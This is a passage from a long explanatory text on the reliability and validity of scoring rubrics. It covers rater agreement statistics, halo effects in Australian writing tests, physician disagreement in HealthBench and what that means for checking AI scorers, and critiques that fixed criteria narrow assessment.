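The theory is most useful for deciding what to spend money on. Averaging over more markers or tasks reduces the parts of the error that come from them. For ranking students, adding a second marker raises the reliability coefficient from 0.44 to 0.53, while adding a second essay question and keeping one marker raises it to 0.59. Two questions and two markers give 0.68. An unlimited number of markers reading a single essay would give only 0.67, because the student-by-task variance of 2.0 would remain.

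Most marking studies use one task, which makes their results look better than they are. With only the traffic essay, a researcher cannot separate general ability from a knack for writing about traffic, so the 2.0 for student and task is counted with the 4.0 for students. With two markers, the reported coefficient would be 0.80, which is correct for these essays, but the correct figure for how well students can argue is 0.53.

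### Estimating each marker's severity

*Many-facet Rasch models* are named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. They place responses, criteria and markers on one scale. For a yes-or-no criterion, the model is

log-odds of "met" = quality of the response − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the marker

where the log-odds is the natural logarithm of the probability of "met" divided by the probability of "not met". Criteria with several levels need an extra term for each step up. If a response's quality exceeds the difficulty of the criterion by one unit, an average marker has a 73% chance of giving it the point. A marker whose severity is one unit above average has a 50% chance, and one who is lenient by the same amount has an 88% chance.

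A computer program finds the values that best fit all the scores together and can then estimate what an average marker would have given each response. Markers don't all have to read everything, but their work has to overlap. If one teacher marks only class A and another only class B, low scores in class B could mean a harsh teacher or weak essays, and no model can separate the two. The adjustment also assumes that a harsh marker is equally harsh with everybody. If a marker is hard on dialect and generous to everyone else, the pattern will at best show up as a poor fit to the model, and subtracting the marker's average severity won't remove the bias.

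The model also predicts how often markers should agree. In the manual for Facets, a program that fits these models, Winsteps' *Table 7 Agreement Statistics* gives an example. One marker has a 10%, 40% and 50% chance of choosing levels 1, 2 and 3, and another has a 20%, 60% and 20% chance. Multiplying the two markers' probabilities for each level and adding the products gives 2% + 24% + 10%, so the markers should agree 36% of the time.

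Markers who match more often than predicted are a cause for concern, although people who run marking sessions usually welcome agreement. The markers may not be working independently. Two people who confer before scoring provide less information than two who don't, and the usual formulas then overstate the precision of the results. In the manual's data, markers agreed 17,838 times against a predicted 13,063, and the manual suggests widening the margins of error by 17%.

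### Human markers with and without rubrics

Without a common standard, markers differ greatly. Meadows and Billington's review of marking research cites Starch and Elliott, who reported in 1912 that teachers gave widely varying marks to the same English examination script. They expected marks in mathematics to vary less, but they varied more. Only some teachers had taken marks off for untidy work. Rezaei and Lovorn describe a later exercise in which 100 teachers each gave the same essay a mark out of 100 without a rubric. The marks ranged from 60 to the upper nineties, and the teachers' guesses at the writer's level of schooling ranged from fifth grade to the third year of university.

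Rubrics usually help markers score consistently. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) found that studies tended to show markers reaching a relatively common interpretation of student work. Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 research review, which Ragupathi and Lee quote, was similarly favourable. Before their own experiment, Rezaei and Lovorn had found no research in which a rubric made marking less reliable.

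Agreement also depends on the grading method. In *Analytic or Holistic*, Jönsson and Balan (2018) compared analytic and holistic grading by teachers. Agreement was 66% for analytic grading and 46% for holistic grading, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.41 and rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94. The two methods look almost equally consistent if only the correlations are reported, even though holistic graders disagreed about more than half of the grades.

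Large, well-funded programmes mark more consistently than a typical school can. NCES's *Range of response codes, percentage exact agreement, and intraclass correlation* gives figures for a US national writing test for nine- and ten-year-olds, which scorers re-marked in 2002. On one task, marked from 1 to 6, they reached 71% exact agreement and an ICC of 0.92 over 3,200 responses. That is close to the best that human markers achieve on essays, but more than a quarter of the children's scores still depended on who marked their work.

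By contrast, *Improving Reliability in Assessing Integrative Learning Using Rubrics* (2023) reports low kappas for a rubric on "integrative learning", the ability to connect ideas from different courses. An American association of colleges wrote the rubric for universities across the country. The low kappas are not surprising for such a generic rubric, especially as the construct itself is vague.

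### An experiment in which a rubric did not help

The most troubling evidence comes from an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn, who wrote two essays in answer to a question about economic globalisation. One was elegant but did not properly answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part and used suitable sources, but contained 20 deliberate errors of spelling, grammar and structure. More than 300 education and business students each marked one essay, first without a rubric and then with one. Most of the education students were already working as teachers.

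The rubric allowed 25 points each for organisation, for handling the argument and for understanding globalisation, 15 for sources, and 10 for mechanics such as spelling and grammar, so the errors should have lowered the score only slightly. The education students using the rubric still gave the elegant essay an average of 68.0 and the correct one 58.5. The business students gave the two essays similar averages, 58.4 and 59.2.

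Over all the ratings, the elegant essay scored about 9.4 points higher, and only 2.5 of those points came from mechanics. It also averaged higher for organisation, for argument and even for understanding globalisation, where it got 18.2 points out of 25 without answering the question, while the essay that answered it got 16.1. For sources, the markers gave the elegant essay an average of 8.7 points out of 15 although it had none, and at least one marker gave it 22, which is above the maximum.

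The markers also disagreed more when they used the rubric. Each group marked a single essay, so the standard deviation of its marks (how widely they spread around the average) is a direct measure of disagreement. It rose in all four groups, and in three of them it rose from about 10 points to about 15.

The design has weaknesses. Everyone used the rubric second, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of rereading the essay. The essays were deliberately extreme, whereas students who know the subject usually write reasonably well too. Almost none of the participants had been trained to use this rubric, and many told the researchers that it was too broad. But these weaknesses don't explain how an essay without sources could earn more than half the points for sources, a criterion that needed almost no interpretation. The most likely explanation is a strong halo effect.

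### What training can and cannot do

The usual answer to such results is to train the markers. In a typical session, they score the same sample responses and discuss the differences until their scores converge. Ross and LeGrand surveyed the research and found support for this practice.

People recommend training markers more confidently than the evidence supports. Rezaei and Lovorn cite research suggesting that the effects of training may not last long after the session, and a 1984 study in which superficial features of the writing still swayed trained readers. They also mention a 1966 experiment in which markers told to judge only content gave lower scores to essays with spelling and grammar errors. Training seems more likely to correct a misunderstanding of the rubric than to change how markers habitually read.

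Scoring procedure can change agreement figures as much as markers' skill does. NCES reports that agreement on its national writing test differed significantly between 2002 and 2007, mainly because its scoring policies had changed. In 2002, scorers commonly discussed difficult responses in pairs or groups, but by 2007 each person scored alone. Discussion may well lead to a better score, but two people who have just discussed an essay will naturally agree about it. Many reports don't state whether markers worked independently, and without that information an agreement figure means little.

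Organisers can also raise agreement by changing the test. In *Interrater reliability without external control*, Lind Pantzare lists tightly specified rubrics and more constrained questions among the standard methods, but notes that constrained questions can harm validity.

### Why doctors disagree in HealthBench

Expert markers also disagree with each other. For part of HealthBench, OpenAI had doctors decide whether chatbot responses met particular criteria, so that it could check its AI scorer against their judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 doctors across 29,511 cases. Each case consisted of a conversation, a response and one criterion. Nearly all the cases were judged by exactly two doctors, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

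The doctors judged criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and their kappa is only about 0.37. Rao and Callison-Burch ran two AI scorers on yes-or-no criteria for research reports. The scorers agreed 78.5% of the time, almost the same as the doctors, but their kappa was 0.53 because their verdicts were split more evenly between met and unmet, which made chance agreement less likely.

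Borgohain and Mariathas then used generalizability theory to divide the variance in the verdicts. Differences in doctors' general leniency accounted for 2.4% and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%. Harsh or lenient individuals therefore explain little of the variance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

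The 81.8% that Borgohain and Mariathas describe as noise in the doctors' judgement also includes real differences between responses, because their model has no term for the case itself. If two doctors agree that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference is counted in the remainder too. A rough calculation separates the disagreement from these real differences. When pairs of doctors differ on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. So disagreement over the same case accounts for about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points, still the largest part of the variance, and differences between responses that the doctors saw in the same way account for about 20.

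Very little predicted which cases would split the doctors. The medical specialty, the length of the response and the wording of the criterion were all of little or no use. The most interesting result concerns uncertainty, which a separate group of doctors had labelled in some of the conversations:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
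| Only uncertainty in medicine itself | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Doctors disagreed more where the user had left something out than where medicine has no settled answer, perhaps because each doctor imagined a different patient. Writing fuller test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, but only partly, since the labels for these features explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It could also narrow the test, because real patients often leave things out.

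Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise the limit on agreement, but their data don't establish this. They compared 34 existing criteria from one project and did not test rewritten versions. No doctor judged the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences of opinion and how much from individual doctors deciding differently from one day to the next. Doctors can disagree with their own earlier judgments often. In a breast biopsy study that the paper cites, pathologists who re-examined slides with abnormal but non-cancerous cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

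### What human disagreement means for checking an AI scorer

Developers usually check an AI scorer by comparing it with human markers, so disagreement among the markers limits how well any scorer can do. When two doctors disagree on a yes-or-no question, any verdict matches exactly one of them. Suppose two doctors judged every HealthBench case and agreed on 77.5% of them. A scorer that matched them on all of those cases would have an average agreement with a doctor of 77.5% plus half of the remaining 22.5%, or about 89%. No scorer could do better. A scorer with 80% overall agreement would match the doctors on about 89% of the cases where they agree. Developers could easily report agreement on those cases, which is more informative than the overall figure.

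An AI scorer can agree with human markers more often than they agree with each other, although people often treat the human rate as the limit. If each marker judges a yes-or-no criterion correctly 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently, two markers agree on 82% of responses, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A perfect AI scorer would agree with each of them 90% of the time. So a scorer that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other may be about as accurate as one expert, with room to improve. For correlations, the equivalent limit is the square root of the markers' reliability, so a perfect scorer would reach a correlation of 0.80 with markers whose reliability is 0.64.

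More markers per response would help, because independent mistakes cancel out in an average or a majority vote. But when experts disagree for good reasons, a majority vote counts the minority view as an error. It is better to keep all the verdicts and report disputed cases separately.

Shared mistakes are harder to deal with because they do not cancel out. If Rezaei and Lovorn's education students had supplied the reference scores, their average would have put the elegant essay well ahead of the correct one, and adding another thousand similar markers would only have made that average more precise. An AI scorer that gave the elegant essay no points for sources would have disagreed with most of the students, while one that overvalued good prose as much as they did would have matched the reference scores.

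## Why a more reliable rubric can measure less

The quickest way to make markers agree more is to stop scoring whatever they disagree about. In the street essay example, suppose quality is the sum of organisation (A) and strength of argument (B). Among the students, A and B are independent and each has a variance of 1, so quality has a variance of 2. Markers score organisation consistently, with an error variance of 0.1, but find argument much harder to judge, with an error variance of 1.5.

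With both criteria in the rubric, total scores have a variance of 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 1.5 = 3.6. Real differences in quality account for 2 of that, so reliability is 2 ÷ 3.6, or 0.56. The total differs from quality only by random error, so its correlation with quality is the square root of the reliability, 0.75.

If the school deletes the row for argument, the variance of the scores falls to 1.1, of which 1 comes from real differences between the essays, and reliability rises to 0.91. But the correlation with quality falls to 1 ÷ √(2 × 1.1), or 0.67. Even an error-free score for organisation would correlate with quality at only 0.71, because it leaves out half of what makes these essays differ.

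A trial with two markers would show the school the rise in reliability but not the fall in the scores' correlation with quality, because nobody has a direct measurement of quality to compare them with. *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on rubrics for AI scorers, points out that reliability checks do not test whether a response can score highly while violating the intended construct.

The school has better options than deleting the row:

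| What the school does | Reliability | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Scores both criteria equally | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Scores organisation only | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Scores both, with argument at half weight | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Scores both equally, averaging two markers for argument | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Of the options in the table, using a second marker for the difficult criterion measures quality best, even though it is much less reliable than the option that measures quality worst.

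### When dropping a criterion does help

Some criteria are so noisy that the rubric is better without them. If v is the error variance for argument, the score's squared correlation with quality is 2 ÷ (2.1 + v) with both criteria and 1 ÷ 2.2 with organisation alone. The two are equal when v is 2.3, where two markers' scores for argument would correlate at only 0.30. When v is higher than that, dropping argument improves both reliability and the correlation with quality.

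If the school considered only reliability, it would drop the criterion as soon as v passed 0.1. When v is between 0.1 and 2.3, dropping the criterion makes the scores more reliable but less valid.

In real essays, organisation and argument tend to go together, which lowers the boundary to 2.3 − 2r, where r is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.5 the boundary is 1.3, so an error variance of 1.5 is enough to justify deleting argument, because the organisation score already carries a good deal of information about it. This is true for the students as a group, but a student like Ben, whose evidence is better than his organisation, would still be worse off.

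The boundary also applies only if a criterion must count either fully or not at all. In this example, giving argument some small weight always produces a higher correlation with quality than leaving it out, however noisy the scores are. But the school would have to estimate the error variances to find that weight, and if it were very small, students might reasonably conclude that argument hardly matters.

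### The same problem in test theory

*What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) describes a related problem that the psychologists Harold Gulliksen and Ledyard Tucker found in the 1940s. At the extreme, making a test more reliable does not make it more valid. This is surprising because measurement error weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between a test and whatever it is meant to measure, so reducing error should make the test more valid. But if every question is equally difficult and perfectly reliable, a person who gets one right gets all of them right, and the only possible scores are zero and full marks. Jane Loevinger named this the *attenuation paradox* in 1954.

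Suppose a rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria, half the students meet each one, and ability follows a normal distribution. If the criteria correlate with each other at 0.33, alpha is 0.83 and the total score correlates with ability at about 0.89. If they correlate perfectly, alpha rises to 1 but the correlation with ability falls to 0.80, because the total only separates the top half of students from the bottom half. The rubric still covers the whole construct, but all its criteria divide students at the same point. A rubric writer can avoid this by including some easy criteria and some hard ones.

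Researchers disagree about how much the attenuation paradox matters in practice. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, objected that an ordinary correlation is the wrong statistic for studying it. When he used one that allows for curved relationships, he still found the paradox, but over a smaller range, and he thought that people greatly overestimated how often it occurs in real tests. According to Engelhard, in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Tucker had accepted the paradox in theory but still advised that "it is safer for the reliabilities to be too high". Essay marking is rarely consistent enough for the paradox to occur, but it is more likely with a long list of yes-or-no criteria of similar difficulty.

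The two-criterion example is closer to what test theorists call the *bandwidth-fidelity dilemma*. Bandwidth is how much of a construct a test covers, and fidelity is how accurately it measures what it covers. With limited testing time, more of one usually means less of the other. *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection* observes that most practitioners and researchers seem to prefer narrow measures, and reviews evidence in favour of broad ones for predicting broad outcomes.

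Revelle and Garner (2023), in *Dart Boards vs. Fishing Nets*, give the algebra. Take k questions with an average correlation of r among themselves and an average correlation of c with some outcome. The correlation between the total and the outcome is

validity = kc ÷ √(k + k(k − 1)r)

and r appears only in the denominator. With four questions that each correlate with the outcome at 0.2, raising r from 0.1 to 0.4 lifts alpha from 0.31 to 0.73 and lowers validity from 0.35 to 0.27. Questions that resemble each other give the same information several times over.

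Their real data come from a survey about household tasks, which they used to predict each person's gender. A scale of five tasks, such as ironing and dusting, had an alpha of 0.85 and a correlation with gender of 0.56. A mixed scale of two tasks, sewing on a button and doing repair work, had an alpha of 0.11 but a correlation of 0.67.

The last pair of figures is possible because alpha is only an estimate of reliability, and usually too low. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* explains that the validity of a total can never exceed the square root of its reliability. That limit would be 0.33 if the reliability were really 0.11. But alpha can be very low when the questions cover different things, even if people would answer each of them the same way next week.

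A low correlation between a rubric's scores for organisation and argument is not a fault in itself, but a low correlation between two markers' scores for argument is. A low alpha does not make a rubric better, though, because a criterion for neat handwriting would lower alpha just as one for evidence would, and it would add nothing to a measure of argument.

Revelle and Garner knew each respondent's gender, so they could check which scale predicted it better. Rubric users seldom have such a check, and they have to defend a broad rubric by arguing that the construct is broad. Reliability is much easier to quantify than validity, which may be why researchers tend to favour it. *Managing validity versus reliability trade-offs in scale-building decisions* (2020) concludes that most trade-offs between the two reduce validity, even though validity is officially the higher priority. *The Road to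 Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* cites a review in which alpha was often the only evidence researchers gave for a scale. It also shows that choosing questions for how strongly they reflect one common factor narrows what a scale covers, though test builders can balance that aim against coverage.

### How a halo effect inflates alpha

A halo effect raises alpha without anyone deleting a criterion. The standardised version of alpha depends only on the number of criteria, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

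alpha = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine criteria and an average correlation of 0.6 between them, alpha is 5.4 ÷ 5.8, or 0.93. If markers let their overall impression influence every score and the average correlation rises to 0.8, alpha becomes 7.2 ÷ 7.4, or 0.97. If a marker copied one overall score into all nine rows, alpha would be exactly 1.

Copying can also make totals less dependable. If two markers' impressions of an essay differ by one level, the difference changes the total by one point when it affects a single row and by nine points when it affects all nine rows. The gap between the markers grows even though each marker's scores look more consistent.

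Good writers tend to be good at several things, so a high correlation between criteria doesn't prove there is a halo. The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who coined the term in 1920, noticed that when employees were rated, estimates of the same man's intelligence, industry and technical skill were "very highly correlated and very evenly correlated". The evenness was suspicious because real qualities should be related to different degrees.

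### Three peaks in Western Australia

Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, investigated an apparent halo effect in a statewide writing test. About 87,000 students in grades 3, 5, 7 and 9 wrote a story, and about 200 trained markers scored the stories. Markers used a rubric with nine criteria, first giving an "on-balance judgement" of the whole story and then scoring eight separate qualities. Seven of the criteria ran from 0 to 7, with descriptors taken from the levels of the state curriculum.

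Total scores could range from 0 to 60, but they clustered near 9, 18 and 27, the totals for a student who gets the same score of 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55% of students got the same score on all but at most two criteria. In one large high school, about 40% of students scored between 25 and 29 points.

The peaks did not match each grade's average score, and the same population's results in reading and mathematics had no such peaks. So the students themselves probably didn't fall into three groups. The 60-point rubric was in effect sorting them into three broad categories, and its internal reliability index was 0.96.

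Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that the on-balance judgement was spreading to the other scores. To test this, they had 27 markers score 632 stories, with each marker scoring only one criterion. Nine people therefore contributed to each student's result, and none of them knew the others' scores. The pattern persisted, and Humphry and Heldsinger ruled out a general impression as its main source.

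That goes too far. The experiment prevented markers from copying a score from one row to the next, but nine people could still read the same weak story, form the same low opinion of it and let that opinion decide the one score each had to give. Humphry acknowledged this possibility in later work. Brightpath's *Our research examining rubrics to assess writing*, an account by one of the two researchers, reports that the halo effect did cause artificial consistency "to some extent".

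Humphry and Heldsinger next looked at the wording of the criteria. At level 2, the criterion for form required "a beginning and a complication", the one for text organisation required two or more connected ideas, and the one for subject matter required some internal consistency. A story that met the first requirement could hardly fail the other two. The education researcher Royce Sadler had already described this kind of overlap in preset criteria. They rewrote the descriptors to remove it and had 20 markers apply the new wording to 300 stories, but the apparent halo effect shrank only modestly.

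The remaining possible cause was the grid itself, in which almost every criterion had the same number of levels. No theory of how children learn to write predicts that vocabulary and text organisation develop in the same number of steps. If a criterion has more levels than markers can tell apart, they may fall back on a familiar pattern of scores or on an overall judgement. If it has too few, they cannot record differences they see. The odd distribution appeared in a simulation where markers favoured repeated scores, but not in one where the levels lined up across criteria and markers had no such habit.

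### The redesigned rubric

For the new rubric, a team compared about 100 sample stories and described the differences they could see, without setting the number of levels in advance. They found seven distinguishable levels for vocabulary and only three for paragraphing. The table pairs old and new criteria that assess roughly the same aspects of writing.

| Original criterion | Scores | Redesigned criterion | Scores |
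|---|---|---|---|
| On-balance judgement | 0–7 | On-balance judgement | 0–6 |
| Spelling | 0–5 | Spelling | 0–5 |
| Vocabulary | 0–7 | Vocabulary | 0–6 |
| Sentence control | 0–7 | Sentence structure | 0–6 |
| Punctuation | 0–6 | Punctuation of sentences | 0–2 |
| | | Punctuation within sentences | 0–3 |
| Form of writing | 0–7 | Narrative structure | 0–4 |
| Subject matter | 0–7 | Ideas | 0–5 |
| Text organisation | 0–7 | | |
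| Purpose and audience | 0–7 | | |
| | | Paragraphing | 0–2 |
| | | Characterisation and setting | 0–3 |
| **Total** | **0–60** | **Total** | **0–42** |

About 72,000 students in grades 3, 5 and 7 took the test in a later year under the new rubric. Their scores formed one smooth hump instead of the earlier three peaks. The reliability index fell slightly, to 0.94.

Humphry and Heldsinger warn against concluding that the old rubric was more reliable, since a halo effect inflates the index. The drop is also too small to be strong evidence about the halo. Only the first group included grade 9 students, and a narrower range of ability lowers this kind of index. If the variance of the scores had fallen by a third while the amount of error stayed the same, the index would have fallen from 0.96 to 0.94 with no change in how anyone marked.

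To check the new rubric's validity, Humphry and Heldsinger asked twenty judges to each choose the better story in about 100 pairs. A statistical model turned these choices into a scale, which correlated at 0.921 with the rubric's total scores. This is good evidence that the totals reflect what experienced readers mean by good writing. It is little evidence about the separate criterion scores, because the judges compared whole stories. A rubric in which every row repeated one overall impression could correlate just as strongly. Humphry and Heldsinger also give no matching figure for the old rubric, so the correlation doesn't show that the redesign improved validity.

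### What the redesign proves

The rubric almost certainly caused the three peaks, which appeared in five successive years before the change and in none of the three years after it. Comparing different students in different years would be a serious weakness with only two years of data, but an unusual group of students could hardly explain a pattern this consistent. The absence of grade 9 could hardly explain it either, since removing one grade from a distribution with three peaks would not normally leave a smooth hump.

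It is less clear which feature of the rubric was responsible. Humphry and Heldsinger blame the equal numbers of levels and describe most other features as unchanged. Yet the team also added criteria for paragraphing, characterisation and setting, dropped purpose and audience, and wrote the descriptors from real stories instead of copying them from the curriculum. Brightpath gives more weight to the change in descriptors. The old levels were so coarse that a student could stay on the same one for about two years. Brightpath compares this to timing a long race with a stopwatch that records only whole minutes, so that the runners appear to finish in clumps. A cleaner experiment would have kept the criteria, changed only the number of levels, and randomly assigned markers to one of the two versions.

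A smooth curve can also appear when a marker still decides everything from one overall impression. Suppose the step from 2 to 3 comes early for vocabulary and late for ideas. As the marker's impression improves, the total rises a point at a time instead of jumping by nine, so the peaks vanish even though the marker is making no more separate judgements than before. Humphry and Heldsinger themselves call the shape of the distribution merely a symptom, and they had seen the same scoring habits in other Australian tests whose results had no clear peaks. They say that the markers' comments and a detailed look at scoring patterns supported their conclusion, but they report no figure for the new rubric to compare with the 55%.

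### The halo effect in the national test

Later evidence strengthens this doubt. When Australia replaced its state tests with a national one, NAPLAN, it based the writing rubric on the redesigned version. The national rubric has ten criteria with different numbers of levels, so the halo effect should have been weak if equal numbers of levels had been its main cause.

The Australian Council for Educational Research's *WAR: NAPLAN Writing Rubric Review* (2020) analysed several years of results and found that a single factor could account for the scores on all ten of the rubric's criteria. That could mean that writing ability is one trait, or that a halo effect is hiding several. The review could not tell which explanation was right, but it found strong dependence between the scores throughout and warned that teachers and parents may read more into the separate scores than the data can support.

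Humphry's (2020) *Review of the NAPLAN marking rubrics for Narrative and Persuasive Writing* used a better test. Some trial essays had two markers, so he could compare one marker's scores for two criteria, such as ideas and audience, with pairs in which each score came from a different marker. If essays with good ideas also tend to show a good sense of audience, the two scores will be similar in both kinds of pair. Any extra similarity when one marker gives both scores must come from the marking.

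He found a large halo effect, especially among the best essays. A 6 for audience appeared with a 5 for ideas 1.9 times as often when one marker gave both scores as when two markers gave one each. For a 3 on both criteria, the ratio was only 1.17. The effect was strong among criteria such as audience, ideas and text structure, and generally weak for punctuation. These ratios may understate the halo effect, because two markers can form the same impression of an essay.

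Humphry suggests, without claiming to know the cause, that markers under time pressure may fall back on an overall judgement when they have too much to keep in mind. ACER counted 57 or 58 score categories across the ten criteria, depending on the type of text. Unequal levels may still help, but they evidently don't prevent the problem.

He recommended fewer criteria, because the scores for audience, ideas and the other choices an author makes were so closely related that a single criterion might capture most or all of what they measured. He also wanted markers to weigh the features in a descriptor against each other instead of requiring every one, and he advised against rules that count things. ACER also criticised such rules, including one that requires three or more persuasive devices.

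Merging criteria that markers cannot separate loses little information, but it changes the weights. ACER noted that audience, ideas, and character and setting carry only 15 of the 47 points in the rubric for stories, and that some writing experts would give such qualities more weight than the technical ones. If one 6-point criterion replaced those three, their share would fall from 32% to 16% unless someone raised its weight.

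## The argument that fixed criteria narrow assessment, and the evidence

The reviewers of Australia's national writing test wanted a better rubric. Other critics think no rubric would be good enough, because any rubric fixes the criteria before anyone has read the work.

### No list of criteria is complete

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) makes the most detailed case that fixed criteria narrow assessment. He limits it to open tasks such as essays, designs and performances, and excludes technical problems where quality may consist only of correctness, efficiency and robustness.

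Published rubrics for written work commonly list 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler cites a collection drawn from such lists that had more than 50. A rubric short enough to use therefore omits most of the qualities that could matter. This may not matter for an ordinary essay, but suppose a student argues against closing the street in the form of a shopkeeper's diary, and it is funny enough to win over readers who disagree. The street rubric has no row for humour, and the teacher has promised that its three criteria will decide the score. She must either ignore the humour or reward it under one of those criteria without saying so.

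Sadler suggests that a list of criteria is sufficient if nobody can find or write a clearly outstanding piece that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a piece that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. The street rubric fails both parts of this test. The diary could be outstanding without getting full marks, and a dull essay could get 9 out of 9 by answering a weak objection and attaching a fact to each reason.

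Panadero and Jonsson (2020) wrote the main reply to the critics, *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*. They extracted 93 passages from 27 critical publications and grouped them under six themes. They found that, with a few exceptions, the evidence was "neither direct nor strong", and that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Sadler's paper fits this description, as it draws on conversations with academics.

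A single good diary is enough to prove a list of criteria incomplete, and no survey could refute that. Sadler goes further and claims that analytic and holistic grading would give different grades to many works, even if nobody made a mistake. That claim needs data, and he has no count to support "many". Messick thought that every assessment leaves out part of the construct it is meant to measure, so the practical question is how often the missing part changes a result.

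A school could also let markers add a point for a quality the rubric doesn't list, if they give a written reason. Sadler observes that published criteria almost never include a provision like this. One reason may be that markers would probably agree less about the extra point than about the listed criteria.

### Criteria overlap and affect each other

Sadler's second objection is that criteria that look distinct on paper can overlap once marking starts. A marker who has scored argument and organisation may feel that those scores already cover everything "coherence" could mean in a later row. Better wording can help, although in Western Australia, removing overlap from the descriptors reduced the apparent halo effect only modestly.

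How much one criterion should count can also depend on another. If an essay answers the wrong question, good presentation should not earn it credit, but a total still includes those points. A rubric could include a rule for that case, but six criteria have 15 possible pairs and 42 larger combinations, and nobody could write a rule for each. Sadler thinks an experienced reader takes many of these combinations into account without listing them.

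Many markers adjust the separate scores until the total matches their overall opinion. Sadler quotes a 1963 book on writing research that describes beginners who choose the total first and then divide it among the rows. The Chartered College of Teaching cites a later study by Bloxham and colleagues, in which university markers tended to judge holistically and turn to the criteria afterwards. If markers overrule the rubric, it can't narrow their grading very much, which weakens one of Sadler's objections, but the row scores then mislead students about why they got the grade, which strengthens another.

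Some direct evidence indicates that a shared list of criteria does not produce a shared standard. *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2015) reports that assessors differed in which criteria they chose, how they ranked them and how they scored them, and concludes that this variation is inevitable at university level. The finding supports Sadler's view that criteria need interpretation, but it doesn't show that the same assessors would agree more without criteria, and the teachers in Jönsson and Balan's study agreed less when they graded holistically.

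Sadler also discusses research in which simple formulas, even with equal or random weights, sometimes matched or beat expert judgement. He argues that this research doesn't transfer to grading, because a medical prediction can be checked against a later scan, whereas no independent fact reveals an essay's true grade. Without such a fact, it is also hard to show that holistic grades are truer. Sadler argues that they are, because a fuller judgement can include more of what matters. But it can also include more irrelevant influences, and he lists the known faults of fatigue, prejudice, knowledge of the student, and the effect of one essay on the grading of the next. He accepts that his criticism of fixed criteria does not by itself make the case for holistic grading.

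### Some qualities have no adequate description

Some qualities are hard to put into words, and Sadler thinks a few may be impossible to express even in principle. He draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through shared experience and cannot fully write down. A music teacher may hear that a performance is expressive, and a student may learn to hear it too, even if neither can write a useful level descriptor for that quality.

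Example responses avoid part of this problem, because a teacher can point to a quality that she can't define. Sadler would go further and have students judge many pieces of work themselves, then work out their reasons after each judgement.

A prejudice can feel just like tacit knowledge. A marker who dislikes a student's dialect may sincerely report that the essay lacks something indefinable. If markers who have not conferred agree, that is some evidence that the quality is real, though they could share the prejudice. Written criteria at least give the student a basis for challenging the mark.

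### Students may aim at the criteria

Sadler's objections are about scores, but a rubric can also change the work pupils produce. Newkirk (2000), an American professor of English, describes a lesson in which a teacher showed pupils drawings at different levels of a rubric. The tree, clouds and sun were more clearly defined in the level 4 picture than in the level 3 picture. The children spent the rest of the lesson revising their drawings until each one had reached level 4 or gone up at least one level. Those on the teacher's side counted this as a success, while Newkirk called it capitulation.

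The best-known research behind this objection is *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress* (Torrance, Colley and colleagues, 2005), a study of colleges, workplaces and adult education in England and Wales. The researchers interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them, and collected 260 completed questionnaires. They found that clearer criteria had helped more learners stay on their courses and gain qualifications. Tutors coached students for exams, commented on repeated drafts, helped them pick evidence for their portfolios and asked leading questions while observing them at work.

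Torrance and colleagues worried that so much help was removing the challenge of learning. In *Assessment as learning?*, Torrance (2007) sums up the danger as "criteria compliance" replacing learning. The same worry applies to language models trained on rubric scores.

The interviews are good evidence that coaching towards criteria was widespread, but weaker evidence that students learned less, because the study did not compare similar students with and without published criteria. It also covered whole qualification systems, of which rubrics were only one part. Some of the extra qualifications surely reflect real learning by people who would otherwise have dropped out or misunderstood the task.

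Panadero and Jonsson point to studies in which students used rubrics to understand what teachers expected, check their own progress and improve their work. They blame high-stakes assessment for much of the narrowing. Torrance and colleagues partly agree, saying that accountability pressures ultimately drive the behaviour they criticise.

### Uniform writing and uniform judgement

The American education writer Alfie Kohn worries more that rubrics will succeed in making markers agree than that they will fail. In *The Trouble with Rubrics* (2006), he argues that markers can agree on almost anything if they accept someone else's narrow criteria and stop using their own judgement. He quotes the researcher Linda Mabry, who wrote in 1999 that markers agree more easily about matters such as spelling and organisation. Those qualities are then likely to have more influence on teaching.

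Mabry also cited research in which students who complied with a rubric got higher scores but produced "vacuous" writing. If that result holds up, it supports the critics better than most of their evidence, because it shows that higher scores did not mean better writing. Kohn gives no details of the research, so readers can't judge from his article how large or common the effect was.

In *Rethinking Rubrics in Writing Assessment*, which Kohn also quotes, Maja Wilson objects to reducing a messy process to the four to six tidy rows of a rubric. She wants each piece of writing to suggest the criteria by which readers judge it. That could produce excellent comments on the shopkeeper's diary, but a school would probably find it harder to defend the diary's grade to a student who wrote a conventional essay and lost marks under different criteria.

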